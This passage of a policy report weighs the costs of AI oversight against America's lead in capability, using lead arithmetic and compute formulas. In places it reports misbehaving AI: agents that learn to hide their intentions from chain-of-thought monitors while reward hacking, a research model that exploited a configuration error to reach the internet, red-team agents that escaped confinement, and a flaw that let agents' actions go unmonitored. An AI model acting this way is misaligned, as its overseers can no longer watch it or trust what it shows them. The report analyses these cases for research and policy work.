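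The short refusals made every model much safer and much worse at science. On s1.1-32B, the average over GPQA and two mathematics tests fell from 63.4 to 32.5, below the score of the ordinary model it was built from. The reasoned refusals lowered that average by only seven points, but the model still answered nearly a third of the harmful questions. They lowered LIMO32B's GPQA score by eight points and made it no safer.

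The training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight Nvidia H200 chips. A developer who counted only compute would have judged the cost negligible, even though one version erased everything the model had gained from learning to reason.

A frontier developer may lose less reasoning performance to safety training. One of the mathematics tests has only 30 questions, so s1.1-32B's ten-point drop after training on reasoned refusals amounts to three more wrong answers. Huang and colleagues also trained for reasoning first and safety afterwards, using a small set of examples from other sources, whereas DeepSeek says that its second stage of training improved R1's behaviour and reasoning at the same time. The smallest loss in the table, one point for DeepSeek32B, came when the examples resembled what the model already produced.

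*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several ways researchers have since tried to reduce the loss, such as using shorter passages of reasoning or freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning while training the rest on refusals. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that earlier fixes had reduced the loss but left a slight one. *SAVeR$^2$* (November 2026) claims to improve safety without harming general ability, by picking examples of moderate difficulty and rewarding answers that a program can verify.

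On balance, the loss looks small for a careful developer and severe for a careless one. But these experiments train a model to refuse requests that any reader would recognise as harmful, so none of them tests oversight of work too hard for people to check.

### Leaving the reasoning alone

A second model can read a reasoning model's written thinking, its *chain of thought*, for signs of cheating. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, examines what happens when a developer also trains on what the monitor finds. The cheating it covers is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a good grade without doing the task.

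Light training with the monitor's verdict added to the grade produced more capable and better-aligned agents. With too much of this training, the agents learned to hide their intentions in the chain of thought while still cheating at a significant rate. Since a developer can't easily tell when this has happened, the OpenAI researchers suggest that it may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by not putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

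The tax is the improvement in its agents that the developer gives up. It is hard to measure because doing so would require the training that teaches the agents to hide. To avoid teaching them to hide, the developer could never train on the chain of thought, even when a rival gets better scores by doing so. Amodei wanted to keep interpretability out of training for the same reason.

### Paying people to check

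Scalable oversight is supposed to reduce the need for expert time, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) works out by how much in theory. It counts the queries that the human judge has to make to a debate's transcript. For any problem that such a debate can settle, the number of queries needs to grow only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds a fixed number of queries.

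Two debaters who disagree about the result of a long calculation can compare their answers at the halfway point to find which half contains the disagreement, then repeat this until one step is left. The judge checks only that step. A calculation with a million steps takes about 20 halvings. If the judge spent three minutes on each, settling the dispute would take an hour, while checking every step at the same speed would take 50,000 hours (own arithmetic, for this idealised case).

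The theory behind debate assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the cost of chips can't be estimated from a small number of queries. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence for debate as primarily theoretical, with limited validation at scale. It also discusses *process reward models*, which grade each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. Most of the evidence for these comes from mathematics and programming, where a step often has an answer that can be checked, while steps in open-ended work by agents often don't. The survey says it is too early to rank the methods for agents in everyday use. Any estimate of their cost in training is a guess for now.

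Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final version of their classifiers, roughly one person's working year. Even at an assumed $500 an hour, that labour would cost less than $900,000 (own arithmetic), so testing a finished safeguard is cheap compared with training a model.

Supervising the training itself would take far more people. One percent of the cost of a $25 billion training run is $250 million. At an assumed $200 an hour, that buys 1.25 million hours of expert time, or about 700 people working for a year. In the idealised case above, this would pay for 1.25 million debates but only 25 complete checks without debate (own arithmetic). The cost of expert supervision therefore depends almost entirely on whether methods such as debate work in practice.

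### How Alexander reached 2%

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates that safety laws would add 1–2% to training costs. He starts from the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, and guesses that METR spends $5 million a year and Apollo $15 million. He rounds the total up to $25 million for a developer doing similar work itself, because companies pay higher salaries.

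He then divides this by his estimate of GPT-6's training cost, $25–75 billion. The result is about 0.03% to 0.1%, and he uses the higher figure. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a number ten times higher. That gives 1% of training costs, or $250–750 million. He adds the second 1% for later rules, such as outside audits, because they don't seem ten times worse than the current bills.

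The steps are reasonable, but only the first is based on anything like an accounting of costs. The multiplication by ten is the impression of unnamed insiders, and the second 1% is a guess about laws that had not been written. The percentage also depends heavily on the size of the training run. If the run cost $2.5 billion and the tests still cost $25 million, the first 1% would become 10% (own arithmetic, still multiplying by ten). This matters less for the largest companies, which the bills target.

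Alexander prices only disclosure and testing, so his percentage would fall as models get bigger. Testing a finished model costs about the same whether it trained on a thousand tasks or a billion. But the cost of supervising everything a model learns from would grow with the training run, because there would be more work to check.

### Whether compliance slows the whole company

In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan argues that direct cost is the wrong measure, even for testing laws. He says Alexander's calculation works only if the testers are strictly separate from everyone else, whereas in a real organisation other teams have to coordinate with them and everyone works more slowly. His example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees are legal staff. They are 2.5% of the workforce, but in his view they strain the business far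 more than that. He also worries that rules tend to expand after a crisis, and that talented young researchers will avoid companies with a lot of compliance work.

Krishnan overlooks the friction that Alexander's estimate already includes. He compares $25 million of testing with $25 billion of training, which gives only 0.1%, but insiders multiplied that figure by ten to cover complexity, staff and delay. He also notes that the leading companies already spend enormous sums on testing and monitoring their models. If so, a law requiring such tests adds less than their full cost.

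The Facebook example can't show how much friction remains, because the number of lawyers doesn't indicate how fast the company would have moved without them. Krishnan also concedes that Facebook presumably keeps them because they prevent enough harm to be worth the slowdown. For scale, a company loses about nine days a year if it works 2.5% more slowly and about five weeks if it works 10% more slowly (own arithmetic).

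Progress since California's SB 53, the first of these laws, took effect in January 2026 is a weak test of how much they slow AI development. Epoch AI's trend line for the American frontier kept rising at about 14 points a year until September. A 10% slowdown would have lowered it by less than one point over those eight months, which is well within the error of a single model's score (own arithmetic). A 50% slowdown would have lowered it by nearly five points and would probably be visible. The scores are therefore evidence against a drastic slowdown, but they are too imprecise to distinguish Alexander's 1% from 10%.

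Leike's account of OpenAI is also some evidence against Krishnan's claim that compliance costs compound, since the delay shrank from nine months to three as the company got used to the process. Delays caused by legal rules may not shrink in the same way, because a company can't simplify a law as it can its own process.

I think the damage from the 2025 bills is closer to Alexander's figure than to what Krishnan fears. The objection is much stronger against costly oversight. Hazard tests come at the end of development and can run while researchers work on the next model. Reviewing everything a model learns from would be part of the training process, and any experiment that needed a reviewer would have to wait for one.

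### What the pauses of 2026 cost

The leading American companies slowed down in 2026, which provides some evidence on delay. The best-documented case is OpenAI's pause in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after 11 days. Because staff also lost the use of the company's best models, the pause probably slowed other research too.

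OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped confinement, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws, tightened its networks and improved its monitoring before restarting.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI has barred internet access for frontier training. This may be a continuing drawback, because agents can no longer practise on the live web. The article also describes an earlier pilot review in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified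 the fixes.

In August, OpenAI had also halted some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. The two interruptions add up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year (own arithmetic). This overstates the lost training because the August halt covered only part of the work, but it also leaves out the time needed to return to full speed. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks while other training continued, so its loss is harder to express in days.

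In two other cases, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew Claude Fable 5. A company that holds back a finished model loses sales and perhaps customers, but it still has the model. Like longer testing, this shortens the measured lead more than the real one.

One company's delay sets back the national frontier only if the companies still working can't fill the gap. Google and Anthropic both kept advancing the American frontier that autumn.

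Most of these weeks of delay resulted from too little oversight, not from scalable oversight, and a developer that plans its reviews in advance can do many of them while other work goes on. But repairing a security system took 11 days, and that is a much smaller job than building a way to check work that people can't judge. The pauses show that a leading developer can survive stopping for a few weeks, but they don't show what a six-month delay would do.

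### Low, middle and high prices

The formula for the classifiers can also give a range for the extra compute needed to oversee training, under different assumptions. The low estimate is the 1% that Anthropic reports for its newest system. For the middle estimate, suppose that a reviewing model takes as much compute to run as the model it supervises and checks a quarter of that model's work. This adds 25%, close to what the first classifiers added. For the high estimate, suppose that two such models debate half of the work, which adds 0.5 × 2, or 100% (own arithmetic, ignoring the judge's compute).

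If most of a $25 billion training run goes on compute, oversight would cost about $6 billion at the middle price and $500 million at Alexander's 2%. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would have 80% of them left for development at the middle price and half at the high price (own arithmetic).

For labour, the low and middle estimates are Alexander's figures before and after the insiders' correction. The high estimate is the bottom of Leike's range for InstructGPT, because that range also includes compute and he expects the percentage to fall as models grow. For delay, the low estimate is the length of OpenAI's September pause, the middle estimate is the length of both its pauses combined, and the high estimate is the three months Leike gives for a process already in place. A developer starting from scratch might need the full nine months.

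The last row gives the results of Huang and colleagues, in percentage points on reasoning tests. They are only a proxy for the loss from scalable oversight, because the models were trained to refuse harmful requests, and no sensible developer would release a model that had lost 31 points. The rows can't just be added together, since a developer that spends more on reviewing models should need fewer experts. "Measured" means somebody observed the number, even where applying it to oversight is a guess.

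| Cost | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra compute, compared with the model's own | 1% (measured, in use, for weapons topics only) | 25% (guessed) | 100% (guessed) |
| Expert labour, share of training cost | 0.1% (guessed from two budgets) | 1% (guessed by insiders) | 5% (guessed) |
| Delay | 11 days (measured) | 25 days (measured) | 3 months (Leike's recollection; guessed for new methods) |
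| Lost capability, points on reasoning tests | 1 (measured, one model) | 7 (measured, one model) | 31 (measured, one model) |

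## Calculating how much oversight the lead can cover

Oversight uses up chips, days and working hours, while the capability lead is measured in months. Comparing them requires calculating how many months of the lead a country is free to use, then converting each of the three resources into months.

### From the lead to the spare lead

A short formula gives the spare lead:

spare lead = L − R − n × T

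Here L is today's capability lead in months, R is the reserve, n is the narrowing rate and T is how many months the oversight lasts.

Epoch AI puts the average lead since 2023 at seven months. If the leading country keeps three months in reserve and its lead narrows by 0.1 months per month, the spare lead over a year is 7 − 3 − 1.2 = 2.8 months (own arithmetic). The three-month reserve is a placeholder, since how much a country should keep is a separate question. The narrowing rate is slightly pessimistic, because the data from early 2025 onward fit a roughly constant lead. With the same reserve, a six-month lead that doesn't narrow would leave 3.0 months, almost the same.

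The formula gives the position at the end of the period, and a country whose lead is growing can't use the growth before it arrives. A country with a four-month lead that expects to gain three more over the year has only one month to spare on the first day.

### What 2.8 months can pay for

Suppose oversight takes a constant share t of the compute that would otherwise develop models. The developer then has as many chips as it had a short time ago, and the rule for converting compute ratios into time gives the length of that delay:

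cost in years = ln(1 / (1 − t)) / ln g

If compute grows fivefold a year (g = 5), devoting 1% of it to oversight delays the developer by about two days, 10% by 0.8 months and 50% by five months. The delay stays the same from year to year as long as compute keeps growing at that rate. A spare lead of S months therefore covers an oversight share of t = 1 − g^(−S/12), which is about 31% for 2.8 months (own arithmetic).

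A complete pause uses up one month of lead per month, so the same spare lead covers a pause of 2.8 months. If research instead runs a fraction s slower than it could, the country loses s months of lead every month, or 12 × s months over a year. A spare lead of 2.8 months therefore covers a year of research that is about 23% slower.

All three use up the same 2.8 months. A developer would exhaust them by giving 10% of its compute to oversight (0.8 months), losing 25 days to pauses, as OpenAI did in 2026 (0.8 months), and working 10% more slowly all year (1.2 months).

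Of the three, the 10% slowdown uses up the most lead. After two years it would have used up 2.4 months, while giving up 10% of compute would still have used up only 0.8. Strange Loop Canon's objection that compliance slows a whole company is strongest here. Scott Alexander's 2% would use up less than five days of lead if it applied only to compute, but just over a week every year if it slowed everyone down.

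Oversight that makes a model less capable also sets its developer back. The frontier gains 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so losing one point is equivalent to a delay of about 0.9 months, and 2.8 months is equivalent to about three points (own arithmetic). Nobody has measured how many points a model would lose under scalable oversight.

The 2.8 months just covers the roughly estimated requirements of oversight in the middle case. A reviewing model that adds 25% to compute use takes 20% of the total, which uses up 1.7 months, and 25 days of delay bring the sum to 2.5 months. In the high case, oversight takes half the compute and adds three months of delay, for a total of 8.2 months, more than the entire lead (own arithmetic, leaving out expert labour and lost ability).

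The share t refers to compute that would otherwise develop models, but a company also uses chips to serve customers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a leading country and a follower, assumes that a developer at full speed uses half its compute for research. If oversight took 10% of that developer's total compute, all from research, research compute would shrink by a fifth and the delay would be 1.7 months instead of 0.8. If the compute came from serving customers instead, the delay would be close to zero. When Gan raises safety research to 25% of the leader's compute, using compute that would otherwise serve customers, the leader's margin over the follower is the same as in an all-out race.

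### A shorter lead and a longer one

The amount of oversight a lead can cover changes quickly with the size of the lead. All four cases in the table use a three-month reserve and last a year (own arithmetic, g = 5).

| Lead | Narrowing rate | Spare lead | Share of compute | or a pause of | or slower progress by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.1 | 2.8 months | 31% | 2.8 months | 23% |
| 4 months | 0.1 | none (−0.2) | none | none | none |
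| 6 months | 0 | 3.0 months | 33% | 3.0 months | 25% |
| 8 months | 0 | 5.0 months | 49% | 5.0 months | 42% |

Every lead in the table lies within the range that tests of released models support, and the release of Kimi K3 cut the estimated lead in one day from up to eight months to about four and a half. With a narrowing rate of 0.1, an official doing the calculation the day before the release would have found that about 40% of development compute could be moved to oversight. A day later, the same calculation would have shown that almost none could be (own arithmetic).

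A country with a four-month lead would fall 0.2 months short of its reserve even if it cancelled all oversight. It would have to accept a smaller reserve or keep its lead from narrowing, for example by enforcing its export controls better.

Putting a compute lead into the formula gives a much larger answer. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander equates America's compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. With the same reserve and narrowing rate, that leaves 7.8 to 19.8 months to spare (own arithmetic). However, the best American models have not been that far ahead since 2024.

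### Oversight that costs more as models improve

The calculation so far has kept oversight's share of compute constant. That share might fall, as it did for Anthropic's classifiers, or rise, because checking harder work may take longer debates and stronger reviewers. The growth rate in the next example is only an illustration.

Suppose oversight starts at 10% of development compute and doubles its share every six months. The share reaches 20% after six months, 40% after a year, and 80% after 18 months. The resulting delay grows from 0.8 months to 1.7, then 3.8, then 12 (own arithmetic). The country in the main example would start using its reserve after about ten months, although the delay would have looked manageable for the first six.

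The time a developer loses to oversight on any date depends on the share of its chips used for oversight on that date, because a developer that gets its chips back also recovers most of the lost time. A government that plans for a year of oversight should therefore use the share it expects at the end of the year. Using the average share underestimates how far the lead falls.

### Less compute for research

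Experiments to find better algorithms also use chips, so a developer that gives up some of its chips might have smaller training runs now and worse algorithms later.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this dependence. They measure ability by a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, counted in the hours a person would need. The time horizon depends on A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on E, the compute used for experiments:

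dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If experimental compute E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E.

The simple formula still holds. A developer that permanently gives up a share t of both kinds of compute eventually falls ln(1/(1 − t))/ln g years behind in both chips and algorithms, where g is the yearly growth factor of physical compute (own derivation from the equation above). The delay builds up gradually. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, giving up 10% sets the developer back about half a month at first, when only the training runs have shrunk, and 0.8 months once the missing experiments have had their full effect (own arithmetic).

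A rule that limits how fast compute can grow uses up much more of the lead. Whitfill and his co-authors derive that halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. For a developer whose compute grows fivefold a year, halving the growth rate means growing 2.2-fold a year instead. That 50% slowdown would use up 2.8 months of spare lead in less than six months (own arithmetic). Freezing research compute at its current level would use up the lead even faster, because progress would keep slowing for as long as the freeze lasted. A proposal to pace AI by capping compute therefore has to specify whether the cap rises over time.

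Support for this model is modest. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose AI models differ in size but use the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, levelling off somewhat at the top, and they don't consider the result decisive. The model also assumes that progress in algorithms is limited by chips, not by the number of researchers. This rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems keep improving their successors faster and faster without more chips.

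### AI that speeds up AI research

In Gan's model, the speed of AI progress depends on research compute and on how much the current AI helps researchers. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed. The help from AI grows tenfold between a system that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader gets from the first system to the second in 18 months and spends 15 of them on the first half.

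The acceleration doesn't lengthen the delay from giving up a given share of compute, because a developer with fewer chips passes through the same levels of ability and gets the same help at each one, only later. Halving research compute for the whole period delays the end by 4.1 months, while the simple formula gives six months at Gan's growth rate, a doubling of compute every six months (own arithmetic from his equations). The simple formula's estimate is higher because the loss takes more than 18 months to build up fully.

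A pause also delays the end by less than its own length if the developer keeps installing chips, because the developer then restarts with more compute than it had when it stopped. In the same model, a 2.8-month stop at the beginning delays the end by about one month, and a stop at month 15 delays it by 2.4 months (own arithmetic). This doesn't add to the spare lead, because the lead is shortest when the pause ends and the reserve has to cover that moment.

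Acceleration changes how much a month of lead is worth. Gan's leader covers about 4% of the distance in its first 2.8 months and nearly half of it in its last 2.8 (own arithmetic). A country could therefore keep three months in reserve throughout and still see the gap in ability change greatly. The calculation in months remains correct, but a reserve that seemed comfortable at the start might be worth much more, or be much more dangerous to lose, near the end.

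Some proposals target this feedback directly. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Nine months is longer than America's measured lead. If China did nothing similar, Chinese researchers could soon have better AI assistants than American researchers (own inference, assuming a lead of about six months). In Gan's model, under a rule of this type, the follower could catch up in 3.9 months if the leader halted at its weakest point, compared with 9.9 months in an all-out race.

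### A rival that learns from the leader

All the cases above assume that the follower keeps its speed when the leader slows down. The AI Futures Project, like ChinaTalk, expects slower American development to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to learn from. The lead could therefore last longer than calculated.

Gan turns the idea into an equation. The follower's own research moves at a speed a, and copying closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap G every month. When the leader stops, the gap shrinks by a + δG a month. Own research keeps closing the same distance, while copying closes less and less as there is less left to copy. The time until the follower catches up is

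T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a

and u compares copying with own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower was keeping pace before then, T equals the measured lead multiplied by (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u. Without copying the multiplier is 1. If copying supplies 80% of the follower's progress, u is 4 and the multiplier is about 2.

In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, and copying supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Gan took the six and 12 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and 81% is the amount of copying that makes them consistent. The scenario is therefore not evidence that the US has a year before a follower would catch up.

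In the scenario, the follower's own research matches what 1.7% of the leader's compute could do. That corresponds to a compute lead of nearly sixtyfold, whereas America's measured lead is between fivefold and ninefold. Gan also reports a version in which the follower's own research runs at 0.42 times the leader's speed. Because speed rises with the square root of compute, that implies a compute lead of about 5.7-fold (own arithmetic, assuming that both countries use the same share of their compute for research and use it equally well). In this version, copying supplies 41% of the follower's progress, and the follower catches up in 7.6 months. Dependence on the leader then adds about a month and a half, rather than six months, to a six-month lead.

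A country that keeps a reserve gains even less from a pause. The table applies Gan's equation to a seven-month lead that would otherwise stay constant. The calculation is this report's own and assumes that the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed.

| Share of the follower's progress from copying | Pause until the lead is 3 months | Pause until the lead is gone | Slowdown that leaves at least 3 months indefinitely |
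|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 months | 7.0 months | none |
| 40% | 4.5 months | 8.9 months | 23% |
| 80% | 5.3 months | 14.1 months | 46% |

Most of the extra time comes when the lead is nearly gone, because copying has faded most by then. A government that refuses to let its lead fall below three months never reaches that stage. So even if copying supplied 80% of Chinese progress, the government could pause for only about six weeks longer than if copying supplied none.

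The follower's reliance on copying helps the leader more if the slowdown is permanent. As the gap narrows, the follower has less to copy and slows down until it matches the leader's new speed, and the lead stops shrinking. If copying supplies 40% of the follower's progress, an American slowdown of 23% would reduce the lead from seven months to three, where it would stay. Without copying, the same slowdown would reduce the lead to three months after about 17 months and eliminate it after 30 (own arithmetic).

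Copying still hurts the leader, however. In Gan's main scenario, halving the rate at which the follower copies lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's own research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3. Even so, a follower that depends on copying is less of a threat during a slowdown than one with the same lag and more compute of its own.

### How slow a leader can go

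A lead can shrink and then hold steady only if the leader still progresses at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. If the leader is slower than that, the follower eventually overtakes it. If both sides use their chips equally well, the leader has to put at least as much compute into research as the follower does. Gan calculates that 0.86% of the leader's compute is enough, but this relies on the same assumption of a very weak follower. If the US has five times the follower's compute and both countries spend half their compute on research, the US needs to keep at least a tenth of its compute on research (own arithmetic).

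The AI Futures Project proposes that, once AI can fully automate software engineering, companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish. That leaves at most 5% for improving models. The proposal assumes that the safety research also improves the models as much as another 5% of compute would. That would bring the total to the 10% minimum, but the published research would help Chinese developers too.

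By the simple formula, cutting research from half of compute to a tenth sets the leader back 12 months, and cutting it to a twentieth sets it back 17 (own arithmetic). Both delays exceed the whole lead. Gan finds that the leader keeps its lead with 5% of compute for research and 25% for safety, though when the gap is narrowest, the follower could catch up in 4.5 months if the leader halted. The leader therefore seems able to meet the floors and stay ahead only if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying and have far less research compute than the chip counts imply.

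The minimum could also be higher for any single American company. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5–10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. In its scenario, China combines about 10% of the world's compute in one national project. OpenAI would then have at most as much compute as that project, and perhaps only half as much, even though the US as a whole would have several times as much as China.

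All of this depends on Gan's assumption, not a measured fact, that copying fades as the gap shrinks. A Chinese developer that distills a released American model might instead keep learning at full speed until it nearly matches that model, and a paused leader would then get little more than the four months in the first row of the table. A stolen model would close much of the gap at once. How much Chinese progress comes from copying is also disputed. A careful planner would treat the follower's dependence on copying as possibly adding a few weeks to a pause, and would leave it out of the spare lead.

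### Which inputs decide the answer

Changing one input at a time in the main example shows how much each one matters. The ranges for the lead and the narrowing rate come from the measurements, but the range for the reserve is only illustrative. The calculations are this report's own and use g = 5 except in the last row.

| Input | Main example | Range | Spare lead | Share of compute covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
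| Narrowing rate | 0.1 | 0.35 to −0.25 | −0.2 to 7.0 months | none to 61% |
| Lead | 7 months | 4 to 8 months | −0.2 to 3.8 months | none to 40% |
| Reserve | 3 months | 5 to 1 months | 0.8 to 4.8 months | 10% to 47% |
| Length of the period | 12 months | 24 to 6 months | 1.6 to 3.4 months | 19% to 37% |
| Growth of compute (g) | 5 | 2.5 to 15 | 2.8 months | 19% to 47% |

Over a year, uncertainty about the monthly narrowing rate matters most, because any error in the rate is multiplied by twelve. Uncertainty about the lead matters more for programmes shorter than about seven months. This favours short programmes with a review at the end over an open-ended commitment, since a government can remeasure the lead every few months but can't forecast the narrowing rate with any confidence.

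A government can use the 7.0 months in the first row only if it believes the optimistic forecast and waits for it to come true. On the first day, the spare lead is four months at any narrowing rate.

The growth rate of compute doesn't change the spare lead in months, but it changes how much oversight those months can cover. If American compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, as the total power of AI chips sold each quarter has done since 2024, 2.8 months would cover oversight that uses 19% of development compute instead of 31%. Oversight that runs on chips uses up more months of the lead when a developer takes longer to replace those chips.

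Epoch AI's 90% interval for K3 is about two months either way, so the error in one model's score is nearly as big as the spare lead of 2.8 months. Averaging over several models and many days reduces that error, but it can't predict a release like K3's. Another drop in the lead as large as the one after K3 would cancel almost all of the spare lead, and a programme that had already used those months would have to draw on the reserve.

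## Deciding how much lead to keep and when to spend the rest

The three-month reserve used so far was a placeholder. The right size depends on what a country wants its lead for, and people who accept the same measurements disagree about that. A government can use nearly all of its lead for oversight if the lead mainly helps companies sell their products, but it may not dare to use any if a few months could decide who holds military power.

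### Anthropic's 12 to 24 months

Anthropic makes the fullest case for a long lead. In its favourable scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so Chinese companies can't match that year's big advances until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to write the rules for frontier AI and strengthen their computer systems. A long lead also gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI safety and attracts allies and researchers, which lengthens the lead.

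The most concrete of these benefits is in cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws on its own and combine them into attacks. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to attack American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws. With the model's help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as they had averaged in 2025. At that rate, a three-month head start would allow about five years' worth of ordinary repairs (own arithmetic). This estimate is optimistic, because the first month probably catches the easiest bugs, and hospitals and power companies are slow to install updates. Still, the chance to make these repairs first is a reason to keep a few months of the lead in reserve.

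It isn't a reason to keep a year's lead, and Anthropic doesn't explain why a country needs 12 months instead of six. In its unfavourable scenario, Chinese models are "only a few months behind" and the US gets no security advantage from developing AI first. That is close to the lead of about six months measured in 2026. If the scenario is right, the present lead is already too short and none of it is available for oversight.

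A government that kept 12 months in reserve would have to double its lead before using any of it for costly oversight. With a 24-month lead, it would have a year to use. Anthropic's figure therefore makes more sense as a target for the whole lead than as a minimum. Anthropic argues partly that a close race discourages safety measures, and a longer lead helps with that only if someone uses part of it.

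### Adoption as the main contest

Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: building the most capable models, using AI at home, selling it abroad, and staying politically stable while the economy changes. It considers the first the most important, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by putting AI into its economy and security services faster. Beijing's AI+ Initiative aims to do this, and Chinese policy also emphasises "embodied intelligence", or AI that controls robots and other machines. In the unfavourable scenario, Huawei and Alibaba also run data centres in many poorer countries, where they offer cheaper models that are good enough for most customers.

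Scott Alexander also expected China to be strongest in applications. If applications decide the contest, a month of frontier lead matters less, because a better model does little for a country until its factories, hospitals and army use it. A government could then keep only a small lead in reserve, but it would have to choose its oversight carefully. Slowing research on future models while companies keep selling current ones, as Parrack proposes, would do little harm to adoption, but holding finished models back for months of testing could harm it a lot.

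The argument is much weaker for military uses. A hacking unit needs a good model and some chips, whether or not the rest of the economy has modernised, and Anthropic expects governments to put new abilities in hacking or drone swarms to use within weeks. Adoption also depends partly on capability. Anthropic says businesses have been slower to take up China's open-weight models than closed frontier models. So the importance of adoption is a reason to keep less of the lead in reserve for the economy's sake, but some is still needed to allow time to repair software.

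### No finish line

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson, reject the idea of a race. They see no finish line in AI and expect both countries to keep accumulating dangerous capabilities and copying each other. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said little about how it had built the model. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which used the same general approach. Arbel and Tokson think the release of o1 helped competitors by proving that the approach worked. A leader that speeds up may therefore help its rivals speed up too.

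They argue that a country could make a military lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it into submission. They also doubt that even very advanced AI could neutralise China's nuclear weapons, since many of their control systems aren't networked. They accept that a lead has some value, as in other industries, but they don't think it justifies skipping the usual cost-benefit analysis. On this view, a government would need to keep little or none of its lead in reserve.

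A possible exception is AI that improves itself, because a small lead could then grow quickly. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit that growth, letting rivals catch up once their own systems start improving themselves. They may be right about the long run, but a rival that stays six months behind will still be behind when models are changing fastest. In Gan's model, the last months of an accelerating race are worth far more than the first. There is also a limit to how much leaks help. Chinese companies have copied American ideas quickly, yet on Epoch AI's index their lag hasn't closed since early 2025.

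A very long lead might even be dangerous. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that if Beijing believed, even mistakenly, that American companies were close to human-level AI, it might start a war by attacking data centres or moving against Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips are made. The essay also argues that American attempts to hold China back have blocked international safety rules, whereas Anthropic expects talks with China to go best when the US is far ahead. Neither claim has much evidence behind it. Both could be partly right if being behind makes a country keener to negotiate but being ahead makes its rival less willing.

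The table shows the reserves these views imply and what remains of two possible leads after subtracting them. The calculations are this report's own and assume that the lead stays constant. Only the 12-month figure comes from a source.

| What the lead is for | Reserve | Left from a six-month lead | Left from a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping the world's rules, with Anthropic's 12 months as a minimum | 12 months | none | none |
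| Repairing software before a rival can attack it | 3 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| Economic strength, which depends mainly on adoption | 1 month | 5 months | 3 months |
| An ordinary industrial advantage | none | 6 months | 4 months |

Three months is the most defensible lead to keep for now, because repairing software is the only one of these purposes with a measured benefit. Three months would be too little if AI systems began improving themselves quickly.

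### Plans for different amounts of time

A government that has chosen how much of its lead to keep must still decide when to use the rest. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks plans by how much political will they require, which also determines how much time there is for safety work.

| Plan | Who has to act | Time or resources for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
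| B | The US government, which secures extra time | 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading company, which uses its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that is mostly unwilling | Limited compute |

America's present lead is long enough only for Plan C. Under that plan, the leading company would use its few months to make AI systems trustworthy enough to take over the safety research, even if the handover were clumsy. The plan doesn't aim to complete the science of alignment. Anthropic's 12 to 24 months would be enough for the shorter versions of Plan B.

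The AI Futures Project uses a similar list. According to the blogger thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the group's Plan B is to sabotage rival projects to gain time, and its Plan C is called "Burn the Lead".

### The slowdown in AI 2027

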